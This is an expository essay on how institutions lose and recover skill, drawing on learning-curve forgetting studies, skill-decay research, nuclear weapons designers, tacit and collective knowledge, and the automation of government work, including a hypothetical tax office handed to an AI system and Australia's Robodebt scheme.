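Suppose that b is 0.322, so cost falls by 20 percent whenever the stock of experience doubles, and that the factory then makes nothing for two years. If it retains 95 percent of its experience each month, it ends with 29 percent of the original stock (0.95 to the power of 24), and a unit costs about 49 percent more than before. If it retains 99 percent each month, it ends with 79 percent, and a unit costs only about 8 percent more. These values are invented, but they show that a small difference in r, which would be hard to detect from one month's accounts, can turn a minor loss into a serious one.

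The same formula describes recovery. Suppose the factory that retains 95 percent had been making five units a month for years. Its stock would have settled at 100, because five new units replace the 5 percent it loses each month. After the halt it has 29. If it resumes making five a month, its stock reaches 79 after two years, and a unit still costs about 8 percent more than before the halt. The stock keeps getting closer to 100, so in this model a factory can recover from any halt, however long, by resuming work.

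A factory can also lose experience without stopping. If this one halved its output, its stock of experience would gradually fall to 50 and its unit cost would rise by 25 percent.

### Ships and airliners

The best-known estimate of forgetting comes from the Liberty ships, more than 2,700 cargo ships that American yards built to a common design during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge gained through production "depreciates rapidly". Their central estimate was that a yard retained about 75 percent of its experience each month. At that rate, only about 3 percent would be left after a year without production.

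That estimate rests on how productivity varied with past output, so anything else that changed at the same time could look like forgetting. During the war, yards were installing new equipment, and some of their productivity gains came at the expense of quality. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used original records from the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building and to try other forms of the learning curve. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had, and thought the true rate "may well be zero".

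In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard studied the L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner that Lockheed made from around 1970 to the early 1980s. Lockheed's output fell sharply in the mid-1970s, and when it rose again each aircraft took more labour than the ordinary learning curve predicted. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained about 96 percent of its experience each month, or 61 percent over a year. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to another.

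Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, disputed this kind of result because they thought the estimates of forgetting left out ordinary disruptions. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, which made the MD-80 airliner, and knew what happened on its assembly line when production slowed. A factory that suddenly has to raise output may run short of parts, for example, and airlines may ask for parts from unfinished aircraft to repair ones already in service. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, a model that included these disruptions closely matched the MD-80's actual costs without assuming organisational forgetting.

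Strikes provided another test, since they take workers off the line for a while. At both companies, costs rose slightly around the time of a strike and soon returned to normal. *Do Industrial Relations Affect Plant Performance?* (Kleiner, Leonard and Pilarski, 2002), an earlier study of an aircraft manufacturer, similarly found that production recovered within one to four months of strikes and slowdowns.

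This is good evidence that a short interruption does little harm. But managers and supervisors kept working through the strikes, often in place of the strikers, and most of the strikers came back. A long halt would disperse both groups. The evidence against Benkard is also weaker than the evidence from the MD-80, because the economists had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute. Kleiner and colleagues claimed only that earlier work had exaggerated how much organisations forget.

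The table shows how much the results depend on the estimate. It uses the same learning rate (b = 0.322) throughout, although each study estimated its own.

| Share retained each month | Where the value comes from | Stock left after one idle year | Stock left after two | Unit cost after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The no-forgetting case that Thompson thought possible | 100% | 100% | Unchanged |
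| 99% | Invented | 89% | 79% | 8% higher |
| 96% | Benkard | 61% | 38% | 37% higher |
| 75% | Argote and colleagues | 3% | 0.1% | About nine times as high |

The later studies make the 75 percent figure hard to accept as a general rule. The evidence doesn't establish a single rate, and there may not be one, since a shipyard full of wartime recruits and an established aircraft plant could lose skills at different speeds. All these studies also measure the cost of something the factory could still make, whereas the first new batches of Fogbank were both expensive and unusable.

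### People who stop practising

Psychologists measure skill decay in individuals by training them to some standard, leaving them without practice for a set time, and testing them again. They usually express the loss in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. The average loss was almost nothing immediately after training and 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that long without practice would do worse than about 92 percent of people tested straight after training.

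People retained physical skills better than mental ones, and speed better than accuracy. They also lost less of a realistic skill, such as typing, than of an artificial one, such as finding the way through a maze. The average may therefore overstate how much skill people lose at work, since 88 percent of the results came from laboratories. Earlier reviews had concluded that the best protection was overlearning, which means practising a task after one can already do it.

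A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. So someone returning to such a task may work at close to their old pace but make more mistakes, and a manager who checked only their speed would underestimate the loss.

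The loss appears smaller in research closer to the workplace. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results from 35 manuscripts and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. Longer gaps without practice predicted greater loss once the analysis controlled for other differences, though groups with longer gaps did not always do worse. The loss was largest for tasks that, like much office work, have moderate mental demands and almost no physical ones.

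The loss also depends on how much a person learned to begin with, since people who have learned more have more to lose. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* reports an experiment in which paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning tasks that included taking a mechanical device apart and putting it back together. They came back up to 114 days later and did the work again for about four hours. The researcher measured the loss as the extra time they took, beyond what was expected, over their first four attempts. The amount learned and the time away together explained 71 percent of the differences in loss between the 31 people with usable results.

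None of these figures applies directly to a weapons designer. Most of the people tested had hours or weeks of training, while a designer has decades, and overlearning should slow the loss. No study followed people for 20 years. Testing also gives people practice, so *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people had retained from what they relearned during the test. Because people do relearn, skill decay alone need not be permanent.

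### The last moment to train a successor

One person told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the United States had "about fifty good designers" in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at seventy, with forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. Interviewees said that a newcomer with a good physics background needed five years to become useful and might need ten to be fully trained.

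Suppose fifty designers are spread evenly between the ages of 35 and 65, everyone retires at 65, and the laboratories stop recruiting. After 10 years, 33 are still working. After 20 years, about 17 are left, all at least 55. The last one retires after 30 years.

The last designers will retire in year 30, so an apprentice who needs ten years of training must start by year 20. Even then, only the youngest designers will stay for the whole apprenticeship.

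| Years since recruitment stopped | Designers still working | Designers with more than ten working years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 33 |
| 10 | 33 | 17 |
| 15 | 25 | 8 |
| 20 | 17 | 0 |
| 25 | 8 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

At the deadline, the share of designers still working equals the training time divided by the length of a career. Here that is ten years out of 30, or a third. The longer a skill takes to learn, the more experts remain when it becomes too late to pass it on in full. If training took three years, the deadline would come in year 27, when just five designers would be left and the shortage would be obvious.

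A laboratory with 17 experienced designers would not look short of skill. They could answer questions about old warheads and review one another's work, and with no new weapons to design, they might not have enough work. A manager who asked for money to train replacements would be asking for people with little to do for the next ten years. By the time others noticed the shortage, perhaps in year 25, the eight remaining designers could train a newcomer for at most five years. That might be enough to make the newcomer useful, but not to pass on the full skill.

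The deadline could come sooner for two reasons. Designers who are not designing anything will lose some of their skill, so they would teach less well in year 20 than in year 1. New designers also learned from a whole community of reviewers. If they needed at least ten experienced colleagues until the end of their training, the laboratories would have to start training them by year 14, when 27 of the original fifty would still be at work.

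Other things could delay it. If retired designers were willing and able to teach until they were 75, an apprenticeship could begin as late as year 30, when the last designer left the payroll. A partly trained designer might also learn the rest from records and experiments. The calculation is not a forecast for the United States, where Los Alamos went on recruiting and set up the TITANS course for new designers. But it suggests why the course had to start while plenty of people could still teach it.

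The forgetting formula doesn't account for the loss of teachers. If the laboratories retained 99 percent of their experience each month, it would put unit cost at about 3.2 times its old level after 30 years and 3.3 times after 31, even if the last designer retired in that year. It adds the same amount of experience for each unit of output whether an expert supervised the work or nobody in the building had ever seen it done. The formula is therefore useful for a pause during which most of the staff stay or can come back, but not for generational loss.

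The deadline would apply to other work too. If an AI system took over a tax office's assessments and the office stopped recruiting, it would still have staff who could assess a return by hand for up to 30 years afterwards. But it would have to decide whether to train more people years before the last of those staff left.

### Losing a skill while people still teach it

So far the calculation has assumed that an apprentice who finishes training knows as much as the teacher. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, asked what happens when copying is imperfect. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, but a few happen to do better. The change in the group's average skill from one generation to the next is:

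change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people in the group. α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the best person's skill, so it is larger for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how much results vary between learners. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the type of distribution Henrich chose.

The term with N is there because a bigger group is likely to contain a more exceptional expert. On average, the best of N people is β × ln N above the group's mean. Each generation copies that expert but loses some of the advantage in the copying. The skill improves if the group is large enough for the advantage to outweigh the loss. In a smaller group, the skill gets a little worse every generation, even though everybody has a teacher.

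In an invented case where α is four times β, the skill survives only in a group of about 31 or more. A group of 50 designers would slowly improve, while a group of 17 would slowly get worse, even if the laboratory filled every vacancy. If the skill were somewhat harder, with α five times β, the minimum would rise to about 83. Small increases in difficulty require much larger groups because the formula uses the logarithm of the group size, N.

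Henrich used the model to argue that Tasmania's isolated population was too small to maintain its most difficult skills. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and he put its population at about 4,000 when Europeans arrived. By then the Aboriginal people of Tasmania had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. They did not make bone tools, although archaeologists have found some in older deposits on the island.

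Other researchers have questioned this explanation. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment and way of life, and that the Tasmanians' tools met their needs. People may give up a tool because they no longer have much use for it, rather than because they failed to learn how to make it. In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues objected to both the model's assumptions and the evidence. They pointed out that in many small societies people learn mostly from their parents and do not look for the best practitioner. Henrich and several colleagues defended the theory in the same journal.

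Laboratory work gives the general idea some support. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity*, had groups of between two and 16 people learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer. Larger groups were better at keeping the more complicated skill. This shows that group size can affect how well people keep a skill during a short game, but not that group size caused the losses in Tasmania thousands of years ago.

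The model is at best a rough analogy for weapons designers, because it leaves out the documents and computer programs that preserve part of their skill between generations. But its assumption that learners copy the best expert is more realistic in a weapons laboratory than in a family, as long as people can tell who the best expert is. If learners chose their teachers at random, the ln N term would disappear from the formula and a larger group would no longer protect the skill. Newcomers since 1992 have had no new test results to judge their teachers by, so recruiting more of them may protect the skill less than Henrich's formula implies.

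## Can a few retained experts preserve what an institution knows?

A government that has handed some kind of work to machines, or stopped doing it, may not want to pay hundreds of people to stay in practice. It could instead keep a few of the best, who would look after the methods, train a successor now and then, and help rebuild the institution if the country needed it again. Whether they could do that depends on how much of the institution's skill its members held individually rather than in the way they worked together.

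### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, later decided that people were using "tacit knowledge" for three different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he called them relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realize the other person needs to be told. Collins wrote in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was of this kind. The Iranian engineers who lost centrifuges because nobody had told them how to handle the parts also lacked this kind of knowledge.

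Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks scientists could describe this knowledge in principle. The description wouldn't teach anyone to ride, because a beginner can't apply a formula quickly enough to stay upright, but he attributes this to the limits of human bodies.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group's shared practice. For example, no speaker has a full list of a language's rules, and people keep up with changes only by living among other speakers. Collins also describes a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but someone has to judge how far a loaf may vary before it is bad, and that depends on what other people will accept. Collins does not expect anyone to make collective tacit knowledge explicit by small steps from what we know now. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*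 (2013), Taber describes Collins's view of individuals as parasites on knowledge located in society.

Most skilled work mixes all three kinds of knowledge, but they have to be preserved in different ways. A patient interviewer could collect a lot of relational knowledge, and one practitioner can coach a learner through a bodily skill. Collective knowledge is harder for a few experts to preserve, because an expert who leaves the group no longer learns how its standards are changing. If Collins is right, a baker who retired ten years ago may still bake well, but by the standards of that time.

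Collins wrote before computer programs could hold a convincing conversation. Language models have since learned from text to follow most of the rules of language, but nobody can extract those rules from a model and write them down as a manual. A machine may therefore reproduce some of what a group knows without making that knowledge any easier for people to learn.

### How a group remembers

Economists had already reached a similar view of firms. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm stores much of its working knowledge in routines, the regular patterns of activity that its members carry out together. Nobody has to know a whole routine, because each person knows one part and recognises the signal to start it, such as a form arriving or a colleague's question. Firms keep this knowledge by using it, so a routine that stops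 for long enough will fade even if every employee stays.

Nelson and Winter also compared a routine to a truce, because it settles for the time being who decides what and who does the unpleasant jobs. People who restarted the work with only the written procedures would have to settle those arguments again.

A group also has to know which of its members to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this shared system transactive memory. He compared it to separate computers that each keep a directory of what the others store.

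Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) tested the idea in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* with 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. They paired some people with their own partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences on subjects such as food, history and television, to remember the underlined items "as a pair". The researchers told half of the pairs which member was responsible for which subjects. Then they separated everyone and counted the items that at least one member of each pair could write down.

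| | No subjects assigned | Subjects assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 items | 23.75 items |
| Strangers | 27.64 items | 30.14 items |

Left to themselves, couples did better than strangers, apparently because each partner already had some idea of what to leave to the other. This advantage was small, and the researchers admitted that it was "not particularly robust". When they imposed a division of labour, the couples did much worse, and strangers beat them. That harm was clearer than the couples' advantage without one. So a written plan of who handles what may help people who have never worked together, but it could get in the way of colleagues who already have their own arrangement.

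Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, point out that firms that rely on routines lose less through turnover, because anyone with the right training can perform the steps a routine specifies. Transactive memory, the knowledge of who knows what, is more vulnerable because it depends on particular people. A retained expert may remember exactly whom to ask about a strange case, but that is little use if the person has retired.

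Sometimes members also have to adjust to one another from moment to moment. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, studied this on the flight deck of an aircraft carrier. They use "collective mind" to mean a pattern in which each person keeps in mind that other people's actions connect with his own, and carefully fits what he does to the needs of the whole operation. According to Talking About Organizations' *With Special Guest U.S. Navy Rear Admiral Tom Mercer*, the ship's commander was responsible for 6,000 people, whose jobs ranged from handling munitions to baking bread. Sailors join and leave a ship's crew all the time, and it can absorb the newcomers because most of the others are still there, which would not be true of a crew that had shrunk to a handful.

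### What the weapons specialists had to relearn

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mainly about the tacit knowledge of weapons designers. Benjamin Sims, the Los Alamos researcher who found in 2007 that weapons skill had changed more than it had vanished, thought they had left out much of the institution. In his account, designers, engineers, computer code developers and other specialists each have their own knowledge, and none can produce a warhead alone.

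They therefore need to know how to settle technical questions with one another, which Sims called transactional knowledge. (This differs from Wegner's transactive memory, which concerns who knows what.) If an engineer tells a designer that a factory will struggle to make a part, the designer has to know whether this is a firm refusal or an invitation to propose something else, and what evidence would change the engineer's mind. Neither can learn this by practising alone, because it concerns how the two groups deal with each other. Sims thought people learned it only by working on joint projects.

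After 1992 the specialists still had plenty to do, but they no longer designed complete new warheads together. The government revived that work in the mid-2000s with the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the laboratories meant to certify without a nuclear test. Teams led by Los Alamos and Livermore produced competing versions. According to Sims, the specialist groups had to relearn how to work with each other as they went along. Each group had kept much of its own expertise for more than a decade without designing a complete warhead, but the groups had lost some of their ability to combine what they knew.

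Sims worked at a laboratory that wanted new design projects, and his argument supports giving it some. The argument is still plausible, because the staff on these teams had to negotiate with one another and had had few recent chances to do so. The project does not show how well they relearned the skill, because Congress withdrew its funding before anyone built the warhead.

The episode was a case of organisational forgetting without the loss of a generation of experts. Transactional knowledge came back, at least partly, because experienced people from each group were still there and had a project to work on. The United States is now repeating the exercise with the W93, which Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years. One engineer on the team had joined from the Navy about two years earlier, with no direct experience of weapons design. Most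 of what he needs to know is secret, so he could begin to learn it only after he had a security clearance and colleagues who could talk to him.

### Does a group know anything?

The philosopher Stephen Turner thinks collective knowledge doesn't exist. In *The Social Theory of Practices*, Turner (1994) argued that nobody has a plausible account of how a shared practice passes from one person to another. Teaching with words is full of mistakes, so people would need a far more reliable method to acquire exactly the same unspoken knowledge. In *Tacitness in Practice Theory*, Turner (2013) calls such a method "little short of magical".

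Turner's alternative is habit. People practise, see what works and adjust, and so come to behave in similar ways, though what goes on inside each of them may be quite different. On this view, 200 officials in a tax office would have 200 sets of habits that fitted together well enough to get the assessments done. Turner (2013) also argues directly against Collins in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, proposing an account of how people come to understand one another that is still social but doesn't need the "collective" part.

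Wegner's experiment does not refute this. The researchers tested the partners separately, and two people who had each got into the habit of leaving some subjects to the other would have produced the same scores. Other philosophers think Turner goes too far. *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998) objects that his account is "needlessly atomistic" and relies on habits for the whole explanation. *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* takes a middle position, starting from the premise that thinking happens in individual minds but concluding that some groups work as distributed memory systems.

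The dispute matters little for someone planning a reserve, because the reserve loses the officials' coordination either way. If Turner is right, the officials only had habits that fitted together. They acquired those habits by dealing with one another, so five people left on their own would no longer be practising most of them.

But his view does change what a government should hope for. If there was never one shared body of knowledge, five experts do not hold a sample of it, and interviewing one of them will reveal little about what the other 195 knew. A new staff also wouldn't need to inherit anything from the old one to work well. They would need practice together and some way of seeing their mistakes. Turner gives the example of American Indians who took up riding after Europeans brought horses. They became skilled riders and built a new way of life around the horse, though they perhaps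 owed little or nothing to European traditions of horsemanship. A new staff with the old files and forms might likewise develop a perfectly good practice that the old staff would not recognise. That would count as taking the work back, since the new staff only need to do the work to an acceptable standard, not the way the old staff did it.

### What small groups have managed to restart

A few people have been enough to revive some crafts. Hawaiians had lost the skill of crossing the ocean without instruments when Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* from Hawaii to Tahiti in 1976. Nainoa Thompson, a Hawaiian who learned from him, navigated the same route in 1980. Piailug had advantages that a reserve of officials would lack. One person can navigate a canoe, the voyage shows whether he has done it properly, and people on Satawal still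 practised the skill.

A single expert can also do a lot for an organisation that is already working, as Geoffrey Taylor did for the wartime physicists at Los Alamos. They had a laboratory and needed him to give them a way of thinking about one subject.

The British bomb programme is a closer example of a small group restarting an institution. The scientists who returned from Los Alamos gave it methods and an idea of what to aim for, but the weapons staff still had to grow to many times the size of that group. Nobody can say how long the work would have taken without the returning scientists.

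Karl Weick gives a theoretical reason to trust a small reserve. Writing about the Mann Gulch fire, which killed 13 firefighters in Montana in 1949, Weick argued that someone who keeps all of a group's roles in his head can "reconstitute the group" by stepping into any vacant role. An organisation can carry on in its members' imagination long after it has stopped operating. This is easier to believe of a fire crew than of an office of 200 people, where no one has seen most of the jobs up close.

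Studies of people who change employers suggest how much an expert loses by leaving colleagues behind. Argote and Ren describe research by Huckman and Pisano, who found that the same surgeons had dramatically different results when they performed the same operation at different hospitals. Familiarity with the team may not explain all of the difference, since hospitals also vary in equipment and nursing. Other research that Argote and Ren review found that staff moving between firms had the greatest effect when whole groups moved. People who join a new team also settle in more easily if some of their former teammates come too.

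Most of this research concerns organisations that lost some of their people while the rest kept working. McNamara found the weapons programmes in good health in 2006, although Los Alamos had lost about a fifth of its employees in the mid-1990s. Evidence about ordinary turnover probably understates the damage to an institution that cuts itself to a fortieth of its size.

### An office of 200 and a reserve of five

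Suppose the tax office has 200 people assessing difficult returns. When an AI system takes over, the office keeps five of them in a unit that still assesses a few returns by hand. Ten years later, the government wants people to take the work back from the AI system.

If the five retained experts all came from one team, they would keep their working relations, an approach that research on moving groups supports, but they would know little about the rest of the office. An office with eight specialist groups has 28 pairs of groups that might need to settle questions with each other. Five people from five different groups could cover at most ten of those pairs, and only if they had worked together before. The best choice may be five people from different groups who once shared a long project, even if none of them was the best assessor in the office.

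If the office chose well, the five could restore:

- methods, including the order in which an assessor checks a set of accounts and the shortcuts that never got into the manual;
- standards, because they could look at a finished assessment and say whether the old office would have accepted it, provided that the law had not changed too much;
- training, since they could write a course, work through old cases with newcomers and explain why the office decided them as it did.

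They could not restore:

- coordination between the groups, which newcomers would have to develop by handling real cases together, though a written division of labour might help them to begin;
- contacts, such as the investigator in another agency who would return a call the same day, because those people will have moved on too;
- a sense of normal cases, which assessors get from seeing hundreds of returns a year. The five would remember what an ordinary restaurant's accounts looked like ten years ago. Statistics from recent files could correct some of this, but the AI system would have to have kept files that people can read;
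- the capacity to teach a full staff quickly.

To calculate that last limit, suppose a newcomer takes three years to train, each experienced person can train two at a time, and everyone who finishes becomes a teacher. The staff then triples every three years. With R people in the reserve, the office has R × 3^(t/3) people after t years, counted at the end of each three-year round. The table also shows the case where each teacher can train only one person at a time, so the staff doubles instead.

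| Years after reopening | Reserve of 5, two trainees each | Reserve of 5, one trainee each | Reserve of 20, two trainees each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| 6 | 45 | 20 | 180 |
| 9 | 135 | 40 | 200 |
| 12 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| 18 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

These figures are invented and rather generous, as they assume nobody leaves and teaching takes no time away from assessments. A reserve of five would still need twelve years to refill the office, or eighteen if each teacher took one trainee. A reserve of 20 would nearly refill it in six. Until then, the AI system would have to keep doing most of the assessments, or the returns would pile up.

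Rapid growth also lowers the average level of experience. After three years, ten of the fifteen people in the office would have only just finished training, and each of them would immediately have two trainees. In the old office, people at that stage would still have been taking their difficult cases to a more experienced colleague.

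## Does government administration depend on unwritten judgment?

The tax office in the last example had a lot of unwritten skill to lose, but real offices may have less. Civil servants work from statutes, forms and manuals, which an archive can keep. If these contain nearly everything an official needs, a government could take work back from an AI system by hiring people and giving them the documents.

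### Rules and files

The German sociologist Max Weber described an office that runs on written documents and general rules. His account appears in *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920. In the passage reprinted in Hurst's *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (2019), officials have fixed duties under laws or regulations, and people can appeal from a lower office to a higher one. The office preserves its documents, and anyone with the right training can learn its rules. When one official leaves, another takes over the post and the office carries on.

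In this description most of the knowledge belongs to the post and its files, so it should survive a complete change of staff. But Weber also expected officials to have thorough, expert training, and he wrote elsewhere in the book that they gain knowledge from experience in the service. An office that lost everyone would therefore need time to train new people, though its files would show what to teach them. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, call Weber's account an ideal type, meaning a model to compare real offices with, so we should expect real offices to differ from it somewhat. His critics think they differ from it a great deal.

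### What officials do with the rules

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public in person have too many cases, too little time and rules that don't foresee every situation. They therefore have to decide which rules matter and how to apply them, which researchers call street-level discretion. Lipsky concluded that these workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". He still thought the rules mattered, and Chang and Brewer (2022) stress that dense rules and clients' demands also limit what the workers can do.

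Some of the habits Lipsky described are ways of coping with overload, such as making people wait or choosing clients who are easy to help. A government taking work back from AI would have no reason to revive these habits.

*Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003), by Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno, collects stories told by American police officers, teachers, and counsellors who help disabled people find work. The workers talked mostly about people and much less about rules. They described bending a rule or doing extra work for someone they thought deserved it, and holding others strictly to the rules. Their own accounts may be kinder than an observer's would have been, but they are good evidence that the workers thought of their job as judging people.

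Wagenaar (2004), in *“Knowing” the Rules*, studied a mid-level administrator's account of her work in the Dutch Immigration Office. He found that she relied on judgment, although an office worker who seldom meets the public might be expected to fit Weber's model better. Her judgment depended on the particular situation, on acting before everything was clear, on what she knew and on her dealings with other people. An outsider would have seen fixed rules and stable routines, but Wagenaar writes that from the administrator's point of view "this stability is hard won" (quoted in *Legal Critical Reflection*, 2023, a summary of the article). One account can show how such judgment operates but not how many administrators need it.

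James C. Scott made the broadest claim in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a history of large government schemes. He argued that formal plans have an unacknowledged dependence on *metis*, a Greek word he used for the practical knowledge that people gain from long experience of one place or task. For example, Paris taxi drivers who want to put pressure on the authorities can stop the traffic by obeying every regulation. During fieldwork in a Malaysian village, Scott watched an elderly neighbour rescue a mango tree from red ants by attracting black ants to fight them, a method that required years of observing both.

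In Scott's work, the people with local knowledge are usually the farmers and residents whom a government is trying to organise, and the officials lack it. This suggests that a new staff with all the old files could still be missing knowledge that the previous staff never held themselves and learned only by asking people.

These studies show convincingly that someone has to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. They did not measure how much worse a newcomer with the manual would do than an experienced official, or how long the newcomer would take to catch up. Weber could accept most of their observations and reply that training would teach officials to make these judgments.

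### From the street to the computer system

Computers have since taken over some of the work that Lipsky described. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how this happened to student grants in the Netherlands. Officials once knew most of the students they dealt with and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

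The grants department installed computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Computers need information in standard categories, so each step the department automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, after which clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the remaining staff designed systems, answered questions or dealt with objections. In this system-level bureaucracy, a person looks at a case only if the student complains.

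Dutch speeding fines changed in a similar way. Before 1990, a police officer could stop a driver and decide that a warning was enough, and a prosecutor could reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera photographed the number plate, a computer sent a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who wrote the software. A designer who has to turn a vague legal term into a definition decides thousands of cases at once. A Dutch court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules used in the student grant system.

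The change also altered what people would need to know to take the work back. Nobody processing grants under the 1986 law had to guess a shopkeeper's income, so losing that skill no longer mattered. To return to manual processing, a government would have needed many clerks, a copy of the law and a readable record of how the designers had interpreted it. Weber's office could supply all of these, provided that somebody had written the interpretations down.

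Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on similar agencies which found that decisions were legally much sounder when expert systems fully supported them. They limit their argument to large offices that decide thousands of cases under detailed law, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

### Officials with AI advice

Later systems advise officials but do not decide for them, so officials still use some judgment. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) concludes that AI changes how organisations arrange discretion more than whether officials have any. In one case it reviews, caseworkers who received predictions about clients said the scores drew their attention to the easier clients. In another, Spanish inspectors using an early-warning tool called SALER had trouble interpreting its reasoning and were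 unsure who was responsible for the result. Both findings date from 2020 or 2021, before officials had today's models.

Researchers can also study discretion by counting how often officials overrule a recommendation. Pokharel and Das (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a limited resource that frontline workers must use carefully. In their model, a worker is more willing to overrule official priorities when places in a service open up. In their data, overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. The study does not test how people respond to advice from AI, because its recommendations came from official policy. It suggests that an agency can't judge its staff's skill from the override rate alone, because the rate also depends on how much room they have to act.

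Some officials may have no power to overrule an automated decision. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) claims that people who review certain automated assessments in Australia can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If so, the reviewers get practice spotting doubtful decisions but not making better ones.

### Robodebt and the missing check

Australia's Robodebt scheme gives a more direct test, because the government removed officials from work they had been doing for years. Centrelink, which pays benefits, had long compared the earnings that recipients declared with those that employers reported to the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation led by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports that this produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers investigated the 20,000 or so that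 seemed riskiest.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later examined what had changed. Its overview, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the officers' old routine. An officer looked through the file for an explanation, then contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to give details of the payments. The department might claim a debt only after these steps.

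Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax office's figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier. If the recipient did not respond, or confirmed the total, the system spread the money evenly over the period the employer had given, often a full year, and then calculated the debt.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in all, and lawfully draws benefit in the other 13, when she earns nothing. Averaging over the year puts her income at $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully declared none. Suppose also, using invented rates, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and that recipients lose 50 cents of it for each dollar they earn above $200. An income of $1,000 would reduce her benefit by $400, so the system calculates 13 overpayments of $400, or $5,200. She owes nothing, but with the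 scheme's 10 percent penalty she is billed $5,720.

The tax office's total is accurate in this example. A person who really earned $1,000 every fortnight and declared none of it would have the same total and would owe the money, so the department could not use the annual total to tell the two people apart. The law based benefits on what someone actually earned in each fortnight, so the department needed a payslip, a bank statement or an employer's record.

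According to the Commission, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people by 27 January 2017, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. Many had never seen the first letter because it went to an old address. Newspapers reported families receiving debt notices at Christmas, and a young man's suicide. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when the Federal Court was about to declare that they could not establish a debt. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion.

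### Was the check a skill or a step?

Most of what the officers did was an explicit step that the department removed. It can be written as three short instructions (read the file, ask the recipient, ask the employer), and the legal reason for it was also written down. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Officers did not need years of experience to know that an annual total could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight.

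The department also used the new approach before the online system opened, when its own staff applied it manually to about 100,000 discrepancies. These staff could have carried out the old checks, but their instructions now allowed them to raise a debt from the tax office's figures if the recipient did not reply. Their skill gave recipients little protection once managers had told them not to use it.

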